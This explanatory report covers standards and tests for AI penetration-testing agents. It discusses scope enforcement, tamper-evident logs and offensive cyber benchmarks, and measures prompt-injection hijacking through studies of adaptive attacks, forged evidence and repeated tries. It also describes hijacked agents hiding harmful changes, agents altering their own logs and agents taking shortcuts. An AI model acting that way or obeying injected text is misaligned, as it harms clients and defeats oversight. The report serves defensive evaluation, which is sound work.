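Suppose a retailer permits an agent working at L3 to test the 256 addresses from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255 and the domain shop.example. SE-001 requires the platform to have rules of engagement and to validate them before it begins. In *docs*, project contributor Hinotoi-agent (2026) provides an optional template for writing these rules in a machine-readable file. A program can then check each proposed action against the retailer's permission, which it could not do reliably with a paragraph in a contract.

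Even this small scope leaves gaps. Permission for shop.example may or may not cover pay.shop.example, which might lead to a server that belongs to a payment company. SE-003 deals with such cases, and SE-002 deals with private addresses, which many organisations reuse inside their own networks. The address 10.0.0.5 could be the retailer's printer or another company's database, depending on which network the agent has reached.

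The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026), a second standard for these agents, adds items to the paperwork, including the legal basis for the test, the addresses from which the agent will attack, emergency contacts, and whether the client's own defenders know about the test. If they don't, they need someone they can call to find out whether an intrusion is real or part of the test.

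On the second day the agent exploits an old web server at one of the approved addresses. It finds a file containing a username and password for the ordering system of a warehouse company that supplies the retailer. The agent was allowed to read the file, but the retailer cannot give permission to enter another company's system. Logging in, even just to test the password, would be unauthorised access.

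SE-006 requires a scope check before each action, and SE-013 applies the network boundary to lateral movement. If the agent tries to log in, the scope software should refuse to send the request because the supplier's address is not on the approved list. The file might also contain a note inviting testers to continue into the ordering system. MR-010 is meant to stop an agent from accepting such an invitation, and MR-012 should keep the boundary in place if the agent accepts it anyway.

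Blocking the login still leaves the password in the platform's records. MR-019 requires protection for credentials the agent discovers, and SE-023 covers how they are handled throughout their life. The platform could encrypt the password, remove it from the text it passes to the model, and refer to it by a label from then on. Hinotoi-agent has proposed a second template for recording where each credential came from, what it opens, and when it was revoked and disposed of.

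Three requirements then call for a person to decide what to do, because the discovery is unexpected (HO-011), raises doubt about the scope (HO-013) and has legal consequences (HO-014). According to Astra Security, HO-003 sets a 15-minute window for human decisions about exploitation and lateral movement. A legal trigger requires the platform to stop immediately and preserve the evidence. A working login to someone else's business looks like a legal trigger, so the platform should stop without waiting for that person's decision.

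The operator can then call the retailer, and the retailer can warn the supplier to change the password. If the supplier wants its system tested too, it can give its own written permission, and a person can add the system to new rules of engagement. APAS also requires a plan, agreed before the test, for reporting flaws in other companies' systems. The final report must list each of these flaws, even if the details have to stay secret until the other company fixes it.

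The log must show that the agent found the password on an approved machine, what it tried to do next, and how the scope software responded. It must also show whom the platform alerted and what that person decided. AR-004 requires the platform to log its decisions. AR-012 makes tampering visible with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next one. But an agent that controlled the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it, so AR-020 requires operators to keep the log separate from the running agent.

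Proving that the agent never used the password is harder. A lack of login attempts in the agent's own log is weak evidence, because the agent might have acted without recording it. The Cloud Security Alliance has a similar rule for stop instructions, which forbids evaluators from treating a missing record as proof that nothing happened. The retailer needs a full record of the agent's outgoing connections, made by network equipment that the agent cannot control. The supplier can compare that record with its own login history.

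SE-013, SE-023 and AR-020 apply only from Tier 2 upwards. A Tier 1 platform must still check the scope, protect the password and alert a person, but it may keep its log where the agent can reach it. That would leave the retailer with a weaker defence if the supplier later complained about a break-in.

### Relying on the results

An agent can stay within scope throughout a test and still produce an unreliable report, for example by missing half the network or describing flaws that don't exist. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry organisation, released APAS on 4 November 2026 to address this problem. It is for auditors and clients who have to judge whether an agent's results can support a decision, or even replace part of a human-run test.

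One of APAS's main concerns is coverage, meaning how much of the target the agent examined. Suppose a website has 100 pages, and the agent finds 40 and tests 36 of them. It has tested 90% of the pages it found, but only 36% of the site. If coverage were measured against the pages found, an agent could raise its score by finding fewer pages. For stronger claims, APAS therefore requires a list of the target's systems that does not depend solely on what the agent found. The client's inventory is the weakest kind of list, because the client may have forgotten some machines. Stronger claims need a list compiled under an evaluator's direction or produced by a separate tool. APAS bars vendors from stating a coverage percentage until a companion document defines how to calculate it.

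APAS also normally requires an evaluator to reproduce a flaw from recorded steps, without relying on the agent's account, before the finding counts as confirmed. For a flaw that lets one user see another's data, the evaluator must observe both the wrong user gaining access and a properly restricted user being refused. A flaw that nobody can safely trigger twice is exempt from reproduction if the original evidence meets several conditions.

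This would affect products already on sale. Astra Security describes an "independent validator agent" that checks its other agents' findings by running a harmless version of the exploit. These checks may well remove many false alarms, but under APAS the validator would still be part of the product under test, so the vendor could not present the validator's results as independent confirmation.

An agent's results can also vary between runs. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* gives the example of an agent that finds a critical flaw on Monday and misses it on Tuesday. A client who had tried to repair the flaw in between might wrongly conclude that the repair had worked. APAS therefore requires a retest to repeat the recorded steps and does not accept a new search by the agent. For stronger claims, the vendor must also fix the number of runs in advance and report the result of each, so that it cannot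 show only the best one.

Vendors must compress all this into a label such as "APAS BB-T2C / X3-C4-Q4 / E3 [P-022] {R3}". BB means the agent worked without the source code, and T2C means the test was done to produce compliance evidence. X3 and C4 mean people did not help with the analysis. Q4 means an assessor can use the evidence package without the vendor's help, and E3 means the test crossed from one trusted part of a network to another. P-022 identifies the agent's tools, access and limits. R3 means the result may replace some specified testing, if the applicable rules and the assessor allow it. Anyone who uses the label publicly must include a sentence in plain language, which most buyers will need.

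A client can learn little from the label about whether the agent is safe to run. APAS has safety requirements, including a stop mechanism outside the agent's control and a halt if the operator loses contact. But the Cloud Security Alliance forbids vendors to present certification as proof that an agent is fit to deploy. A client who wants both assurances would need something like APTS as well. The two standards agree about the supplier's password. If the agent had logged in with it and found a serious flaw, the login would still count as out-of-scope activity under APAS, and the vendor's claim for that test would be invalid.

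No vendor can obtain an APAS certificate yet. Three companion documents must come first, covering how evaluators run their tests, what each type of test requires, and how to encode the results. They will contain many of the thresholds, so it is too early to tell how demanding the standard will be in practice.

### Access to less restricted models

Testers also depend on the company that makes the model, whose misuse filters can block legitimate work. One solution is to vet customers, as in Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme OpenAI announced in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and businesses can request access for a whole team. Members must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid unauthorised testing.

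An identity check can discourage misuse and gives the AI company someone to hold responsible, but it does not show that the owner of a particular server has agreed to an attack. A verified tester can type the wrong address, and a hijacked agent can target a server outside the agreed scope. Testers therefore still need rules of engagement and scope software, whichever model they use.

Changing to a less restricted model also changes the platform. Under APTS, TP-021 requires vendors to disclose the model they use, and TP-022 requires them to reconfirm their compliance after a material change to it. Similarly, under APAS, a change of model version invalidates the affected claims until an evaluator renews them. Without these rules, a vendor could pass its assessment with a model that refuses risky requests and then use a less restricted one in the tests it sells.

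### The value of a standard without certification

Nobody certifies platforms under APTS. OWASP requires no outside audit, so a vendor can claim a tier based on its own assessment. Astra Security concedes that vendors could make unverified claims and advises buyers to ask for evidence. APTS is also an early-stage OWASP incubator project, and its requirements may still change.

The people behind the standard have a commercial interest. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* reports that every project lead, technical reviewer and named contributor worked for Astra Security when the standard appeared. The critique warns that the higher tiers might match features that Astra already has and smaller competitors cannot afford, though it does not accuse the company of bad faith. Astra uses the standard, which it describes as "Version 1.0", to market its own product. APAS has a similar problem. The four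 people it credits all work for Terra Security, which also sells AI penetration tests, although APAS itself says that a standard written by a company in the market must not pass as neutral.

The critique also points out that APTS requires platforms to flag text that looks like an instruction but sets no acceptable rate of false alarms. This is a serious gap, because two vendors could meet the requirement with filters of very different quality. Another objection is that the standard was written for a single decision-maker, while many products now divide the work among several agents. MR-022 covers trust between models, but APAS goes further and requires vendors to declare every agent involved and how far each can delegate.

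OWASP lists a requirement on the location of data, TP-007, though only as a SHOULD, so the critique is wrong that APTS ignores where a client's data goes when an outside model processes it. APAS is again stricter, requiring vendors to name each destination for the client's data, including the model provider, and to state the country and how long the data stays there.

There is still a good case for publishing an imperfect standard now. Companies are already selling these agents, and a neutral committee might take years to agree on a text. Vendors know from experience how their agents fail. The basic requirements of Tier 1, such as a fixed scope and a working stop button, would be hard for any one company to turn to its advantage. Anyone can propose changes, though the project leads decide what goes in. The project accepted the template for rules of engagement a day after its author submitted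 it.

APTS is also useful to a buyer who does not trust the vendor's self-assessment. A contract can cite each requirement by number and version, so a false claim could become a breach of contract. OWASP's *Evidence Request Checklist* suggests first requesting five items, including a sample log tied to a finding and a record of someone using the stop button. It also recommends asking for a log of an out-of-scope action that the platform blocked.

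Buyers can test some of this themselves before they give an agent access to important systems. The retailer, for example, could set up its own decoy machine just outside the approved range and leave the decoy's password on a machine inside the range. The decoy's network records would show whether the agent had tried to connect. A single connection would show that the scope check had failed, though one trial without a connection would not prove that the agent always stays within the range.

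## Testing whether an agent can be hijacked

An auditor can use a decoy machine to detect that an agent has left its scope, but has no equally definite check for a requirement that the agent "resists prompt injection". The standard has to specify the number of trials, the allowed failure rate, and the kind of attack the agent must resist.

### Turning the requirement into a test

Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices. The test designer picks a legitimate task for it, such as summarising the day's invoices and drafting replies to suppliers. The designer then chooses a goal for the attacker, such as redirecting one supplier's payments to a different bank account. The test also needs an entry point, a place where a real attacker could put text that the agent will read. The body of an email is a realistic choice because anyone can send one.

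The auditor runs the agent on a copy of the payment system and then checks whether the account number has changed. The agent's own summary is unreliable, since a hijacked agent may leave the change out.

The auditor must also check whether the agent finished the user's task. An agent that refused to open any email would resist every attack in this test, but it would process no invoices. AgentDojo, a test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, measures both usefulness and resistance to attack, according to its page in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests. The most worrying outcome is that the agent changes the account number and still writes a good summary, because the user then has no reason to look further.

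### New attacks on an old model

CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, used AgentDojo to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study published in January 2025. The model is now long out of date but was then among the best at resisting hijacking. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AISI then devised new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

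The testers developed their attacks on some of the user tasks in a simulated office and measured the 81% success rate on others, so the attacks worked on tasks they had not been tuned for. They also worked in AgentDojo's simulated travel, banking and messaging environments. A supplier who quoted the 11% figure would have misled customers about their risk, even though the measurement was real.

An average can also hide which attacks succeed. Across five attacker goals, CAISI found an average success rate of 57%, with large differences between goals. The agent often ran a malicious program, which could give an attacker a foothold for an ordinary intrusion. It was much less likely to complete a long attack that involved stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. A standard should require a separate result for each goal, since a company might tolerate an occasional unwanted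 email but not the loss of its files.

### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, later gathered far more attacks by offering the public $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The scenarios covered agents that use business tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

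In the competition described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not consistently harder to hijack, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable model is safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

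Dziemian and colleagues also reran successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus 4.5. An auditor who reuses attacks from tests of weak models could therefore pass a stronger model too easily.

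The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers had also asked for suppliers' extra filters to be turned off. But a hijacking rate also depends on the attackers' skill, and these rates include every failed experiment by participants of very mixed skill. Dziemian and colleagues' conclusion that the rates are an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn is therefore doubtful. When the researchers reran only attacks that had already beaten some model, the rate for Opus 4.5 rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. On a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, it was 4.7% for a single try, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

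Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed the competition, and its models did best. But participants saw the models under random false names, so it would have been hard for them to put less effort into attacking Claude.

### False evidence without instructions

An attacker may not need to give the agent any instructions. If a forged log entry marks a break-in as already dealt with, an agent that investigates alerts might close the case. A filter that looks for instructions would miss the forged entry because it contains none.

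*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, September 2026) tested this kind of deception. The researchers built 11 web-based CTFs, and six models found the correct flag in 41% of trials. They then took challenges the models could usually solve and added one trap at a time, such as a fake flag or a link to an administration page that led nowhere. Some traps gave instructions, and others only planted false evidence. The real flaw and the route to the flag stayed the same, so the researchers could compare each model's results with and without the trap.

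GPT-OSS 120B lost roughly half to two-thirds of its successes to the two most damaging kinds of trap, which advertised false goals or tempting places to explore, while Gemma-4 31B lost almost none. Agents that still found the flag typically needed about 20 more turns and 2,000 more tokens (small pieces of text) of reasoning. An attacker could therefore slow down a defender's agent without fooling it completely, which might be enough during a fast intrusion.

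Each model attempted each clean challenge only five times under the main prompt, so small differences may be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the larger losses. Golinelli and colleagues fixed the traps in advance and used the same ones on every model. An attacker who watched a particular agent and adjusted the traps could probably do more damage. But nobody had warned the agents that the evidence might be false, and a warning might have helped.

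The paired design, which compares an agent's performance with and without an attack, would improve other hijacking tests too. If the invoice agent completes 90% of its tasks on clean email and 60% when the email contains an attack, the company learns that attacks disrupt the agent's work even if they never get it to change a bank account.

### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker who can send one email can usually send fifty. Let *p* be the chance that a single try succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if the tries are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

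1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attacker with a 5% chance of success per try has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries (1 − 0.95^50). A supplier who advertises 95% resistance is therefore offering little protection against a persistent attacker.

The same arithmetic applies to one email sent to many people. In its 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives a success rate of 0.1% for a single try on Gray Swan's updated benchmark. An attack with that success rate that reached 1,000 agents would have about a 63% chance of hijacking at least one.

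Actual success rates often rise more slowly than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reported one example from February 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. The table compares that result with three others. Its last column shows what the formula predicts from the average success rate for one try.

| Model and test | One try | Several tries | Formula |
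|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five attacker goals (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| The same test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, updated Gray Swan benchmark (Anthropic) | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | About 6% |

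The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If each try succeeds 10% of the time in one scenario and never in another, the average is 5%, and the formula predicts a 92% success rate after 50 tries. In fact, the attacker would almost certainly succeed in the first scenario and never in the second, for an average of about 50%.

This is little comfort to the company, because a real attacker can choose the first scenario. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their fiftieth try may be better than their first. Measuring success after many tries, for each goal and entry point, is safer than calculating it from an average.

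### What a clean result proves

If attacks on an agent succeeded 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no hijack in *n* independent trials would be 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at 299 trials. An auditor who runs 299 such trials without a hijack can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate of the attacks is below 1%.

The number of trials needed to claim that attacks succeed less often than a given rate is roughly three divided by that rate, provided no attack succeeds. A claim of less than 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials. An auditor who wants to allow for one successful attack and still claim a rate below 1% must plan for 473 trials from the start. Even with a 1% chance per try, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

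The trials must also be independent. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent with its strongest safeguards on. The attacker had ten tries in each of 110 scenarios, and none succeeded. If all 1,100 tries were independent, the auditor could claim that fewer than 0.3% of tries would succeed. But tries in the same scenario are similar, and if the auditor counts each scenario once, the results support only the claim that the attacker would succeed within ten tries in fewer than about 2.7% of such scenarios.

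A more serious problem with this result is that the testers reused attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, to test the newer models. The calculation treats these attacks as a random sample of those the agent will meet later. But real attackers discard what fails and keep looking for something that works, so a limit calculated from old attacks does not apply to new ones, however many times the auditor repeats the old ones.

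### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how large this error can be. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original evaluations, most of these defences had kept attackers' success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Against one defence, which trained a model to resist known kinds of attack, the success rate rose from 2% on a fixed test to 96%.

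Nasr and colleagues tested defences using both human attackers and automated methods. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. More than 500 people entered the human competition, so this does not show that one person would beat the program. The result does suggest that an audit based only on automated attacks would miss weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defences, since a defence should not depend on attackers not knowing how it works.

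Automated attackers have since improved. Gray Swan's Shade is an AI system that learns to hijack agents by practising on them. In tests of coding agents without extra safeguards, an earlier version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93%. Opus 5 had looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the old version, but Fable 5.1 did better against the new one.

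Anthropic regards the new attacker as a stress test and does not expect such high rates in practice. Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios it was scored on, and it had 200 attempts at each. Most criminals cannot rehearse in a copy of the victim's exact setup, and repeated failures might give them away. However, an attacker who buys the same product can rehearse on a similar setup and then send the victim only the attack that worked.

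Adding filters that inspect outside material before the model acts on it cut Shade's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

### Writing a requirement that lasts

A fixed set of attacks soon becomes a test of whether the supplier has dealt with those attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, for example, the success rate against Opus 5 after 15 tries was 2.0% when the model came out, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It was 4.8% in Anthropic's later report, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also changed which safety filters were on during testing, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

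A standard should therefore specify how hard the testers must try and let them choose the attacks. For the invoice agent, it might require two experienced testers to spend two weeks looking for attacks, with full knowledge of the defences and an automated attacker that gets 200 tries at each goal. The report would give the success rate for each goal after one try and after all 200, and the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed. Stating the required effort matters more than the exact numbers chosen, because two suppliers' results are hard to compare if one hired experts and the other downloaded a list of old attacks.

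Testers must also attack the whole product that customers will use, because testing only the new model can miss weaknesses in the rest of the system. Fable 5.1 passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a safety filter flags them. In tests with the stronger version of Shade and no extra safeguards, attacks on the whole system succeeded 56.87% of the time. Every success came through Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

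A standard should require retests at fixed intervals as well as after each change to the agent, because attackers keep improving. Every three months would be a reasonable start, since Dziemian and colleagues hope to update their benchmark about that often. Testers should withhold some of their new attacks from the supplier, so that the supplier cannot train against them before the next test.

Even a demanding test can't prove that nobody will find a successful attack, so the standard still needs firm limits enforced outside the model. For the invoice agent, software could block every change to a supplier's bank account until an employee confirms it by calling the supplier on a known number.

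The auditor can test that limit as in the alert-triage example, by using the agent's credentials to request a change directly. If the payment system refuses, the supplier's money is safe from this attack even if the model is hijacked 90% of the time. The auditor should then try every other way to divert the same money, such as creating a new supplier with the attacker's account number.

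## Choosing tasks that resemble real attacks

An agent that resists hijacking can still do harm if its operator uses it to break into other people's networks. The most convincing test of an agent's ability to attack would be against a working company whose defenders had no warning, but few owners would agree to that, and nobody could repeat the test under the same conditions. Testers therefore design tasks that keep some features of a real intrusion and leave out others.

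### Eight kinds of realism

A fully realistic task would have an agent attack software that an organization uses, as CISA's red team did when it broke into a US federal agency. Many benchmarks instead use small programs written for the test, which have less code to search and fewer dead ends. The red team first got in through an N-day, so its members could read about the flaw beforehand. A task built on an N-day can't show whether an agent would find a zero-day, partly because the model's training data may have included a description of the flaw.

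Nobody told the team which server to attack, but benchmarks often name the target. Some also describe the flaw, and that description made a large difference in the early GPT-4 experiment. The team could also choose its own path, including phishing. Some tasks have only one path to the goal, so they can't test that choice.

The agency had many machines, and it had defenders. An agent that attacks a single machine never needs lateral movement. If nobody is watching, it can also try thousands of passwords in a row, which would set off alarms at many companies. Defences and the consequences of being noticed are separate, because a firewall can block an attack without anyone learning of it, and an alarm can alert staff without blocking anything.

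The team also aimed to control the agency's most important systems, as a real attacker might. Crashing a program is often a step towards an attack, but a crash alone is rarely much use to a thief.

The table compares six types of task on these eight dimensions. Individual benchmarks vary, so the entries describe typical cases.

| Dimension | Knowledge questions | CTF tasks | Known-flaw tasks | Bug-bounty tasks | Scenario tasks | Attacks on real systems |
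|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | None | Usually invented | Real | Real | Real programs in an invented company | Real |
| Flaw | None | Planted | Public | Public by the time of the test | Planted | Usually unknown |
| Hints | Possible answers | The target, and that a flaw exists | Often a description of the flaw | Vary | Vary | Starting point and goal |
| Path | None | Usually fixed | Usually fixed | Usually fixed | Several | Open |
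| Machines | None | One | One | Usually one | Many | One or more |
| Defences | None | Rare | Sometimes | Sometimes | Simulated | The system's own |
| Cost of being noticed | None | None | None | None | Sometimes | Usually none so far |
| Objective | A correct answer | A hidden string | A crash, or control of a program | A flaw that a company paid for | An attacker's goal | An attacker's goal |

### Knowledge questions

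Multiple-choice questions test only a model's knowledge of security. A program compares the answers with a key, so even a test with thousands of questions is cheap to run.

In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) compared models' security knowledge with their practical skill. CAIBench combines knowledge questions, CTF tasks, cyber ranges, tests of how models handle private data, and contests in which agents attack each other's machines while defending their own. Models mostly scored between 70% and 89% on the knowledge questions, but only about 20% to 50% on tasks that required action.

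Those percentages are hard to compare, because harder questions would have narrowed the gap. The models' rankings are better evidence. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 scored nearly the same on CyberMetric, one of the question sets, with 88% and 87%. But on Cybench, GPT-5 solved 28% of the tasks and Qwen3-32B solved 10%.

All of these models are now old. Alias Robotics, the company behind CAIBench, also tested its own models, and one of those had the top CyberMetric score, 89%. Knowledge questions don't test any of the actions an attacker takes, and none of the five cyber tests Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 was a knowledge test.

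### CTF tasks

A CTF task tests only the ability to find and exploit a flaw in a small, self-contained system. Cybench takes its tasks from four hacking competitions for people. The tasks cover areas such as cryptography, websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Grading is automatic, and in the version described in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), the agent gets up to three attempts to submit the flag.

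In a CTF task, the agent knows that a solution exists, which is a large hint. A real intruder may spend a week on a server that has no usable flaw. CTF tasks also identify the target in advance and have no active defences, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026). A captured flag does not show how the agent got it, and *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) documents that some agents take shortcuts.

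The best Cybench score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task on the first attempt. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of its tasks. It can still show that a new model has reached the same level, but not how far the model's ability exceeds it.

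*CT0* (2026), a report on a specialised security model, deals with saturation by scoring 171 smaller steps within the Cybench tasks. The model completed 21.1% of the steps, compared with 7.6% for the general model it was built on. Scoring steps makes it possible to distinguish between models again, but the tasks are no more realistic than before, and part of the added difficulty comes from the rules. Each model had one attempt per step, while the same research programme had earlier allowed three attempts at a whole task, with hundreds of interactions in each.

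Published Cybench scores may cover different sets of tasks. The benchmark has 40 tasks, but *Beyond Success Rate* used 39, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues reported on 35, and the earlier tests in *CT0* covered 33.

NYU CTF Bench, a set of about 200 tasks from student competitions, is probably about as hard as Cybench. According to Siddik, an older agent system called D-CIPHER scored 22% on NYU CTF Bench and 22.5% on Cybench. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, February 2026) listed the best score on NYU CTF Bench as 22%, which may make it look harder than Cybench.

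Irregular also has a private set of small tasks, called Atomic Tasks, that models should not have seen in training. Success on the hard ones stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late that autumn. Keeping tasks secret prevents memorisation, but it doesn't stop better models from solving them. In mid-2026, *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) listed a few kinds of problem that agents still struggled to solve in live competitions, including new mathematical cryptography and race conditions, which are flaws that appear only when operations happen in a particular order. If agents keep improving at this pace, they may soon solve these too.

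Testers can make old CTF tasks more realistic by changing the environment around them. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) puts 40 web tasks on one machine and does not tell the agents what is there. The agents have to find the targets, decide which to try first and give up on those that lead nowhere. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 11 correct flags, but it also submitted two wrong ones. GPT 5.2 submitted seven flags and DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted eight, all correct. Stronger models have since replaced all three. The 40 services are unrelated, so *CTFExplorer* mainly tests how agents choose targets, and much less how they move through a network.

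### Known flaws in real software

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on flaws in real programs. The agent gets the program's code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. This isolates the ability to understand a flaw in a large body of code, and a script can check the result. Zhuo and colleagues listed a best score of 28.9%. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) cites developers' figures of 85.6% for GPT-5.5 Cyber and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, so CyberGym is approaching saturation too.

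Triggering a flaw may only crash the program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can go further and use the flaw to run their own commands. The agents receive the code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must develop a working exploit from these. The 898 tasks come from ordinary programs, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Each target holds a flag that the agent can read only by breaking the target's security rules. A second AI agent reads the record of the attack to check that the exploit used the intended flaw.

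In the main test, which had a two-hour limit and common defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. The researchers then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. The defences probably explain most of this drop, but chance may explain some, because an agent that succeeds once can fail on a second try and the researchers did not repeat the tasks it had failed.

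Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the authors, but the academic authors designed the benchmark. According to Anthropic, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview until ExploitGym and ExploitBench appeared. ExploitBench measures how far an agent gets towards a working exploit, so an agent that fails halfway still earns some credit. Newer models have probably raised the scores on both. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of the company's published cyber tests.

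CVE-Bench has 40 exploitation tasks and is named after CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. The highest CVE-Bench score in Zhuo and colleagues' list was 12.5%, which is now outdated. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 89.6% on a separate test, CVE Rediscovery, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

None of these tests covers choosing a target or anything an attacker does after taking over the first program. Agents may also succeed partly from memory, because descriptions of many of the flaws, and fixes for them, are public.

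Some companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws in their products. BountyBench turns 40 bounty cases into tasks. The size of a bounty roughly indicates how much the flaw mattered to the software's owner, which no CTF task can show. A program checks whether the agent's exploit works. Anthropic did not report BountyBench results for Opus 5, and older models' results would be a poor guide to the abilities of today's models.

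Agents also compete for live bounties. XBOW, which makes an AI penetration tester, reported in 2025 that its agent had topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a large bug-bounty platform. The companies paying the bounties had good reason to check each report, so the flaws were probably real. But hunters on such platforms choose their own targets, and a high rank does not show how often they fail.

### Scenario tasks

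Zhuo and colleagues wrote in February that existing benchmarks left out important parts of an attack, such as combining several exploits and sending commands to machines the attacker already controls. Scenario tasks are meant to cover more of an attack. Cyber ranges are too, usually with more attention to the network itself.

Irregular bases *CyScenarioBench* on real incidents. It works out which decisions the attackers made and draws an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each step. It then builds a new environment to match, with websites, monitoring software and simulated employees who vary in how careful they are. In some scenarios the agent must find login details in recordings of meetings.

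Some tasks in the benchmark test a single skill, others test one route through the tree, and the largest simulate a whole attack with several possible routes. The larger ones isolate what Irregular calls orchestration, the ability to combine many steps into a plan and change it when something fails. For example, two agents may be equally good at exploiting a server, but one may forget which password opens which machine.

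The benchmark records success as well as mistakes, such as dead-end plans and wrong turns in the tree. Irregular admits it can only roughly measure how small errors build up over a long task. The benchmark does not yet fully cover several agents working together, and simulated employees can't reproduce everything that real ones do. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how realistic they are.

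The best published score is 76.3%, for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's comparison also lists 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a footnote, the two companies' scores come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison between the two Claude models is more reliable than the one with OpenAI's model.

Task sets can also be small. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the model's attack skills "competent but clearly bounded" after a test with 10 CyScenarioBench tasks and 40 Atomic ones. If each CyScenarioBench task is scored as a pass or a fail, one more success raises the score on that set by ten percentage points.

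### FrontierCyber and attacks on real systems

Testers can also give an agent current software and ask it to find flaws that nobody knows about. Success is strong evidence of skill, since the agent can't have remembered the answer. The test is less useful for comparing models, because the result depends on luck, the software chosen and how long the agent is allowed to search. Once a flaw becomes public, testers can't repeat the test fairly, because later agents may already know about the flaw.

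Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, announced in 2026, is an attempt to make such tests repeatable by fixing the conditions of attacks on real systems. Each challenge has an environment, an objective and a configuration. The environment is the system under attack, such as a physical phone, a router or a database, with its normal protections where possible. The objective is the result the agent must achieve, such as reading someone's messages. The configuration sets the agent's starting access, tools and information, and how much time or text it may use.

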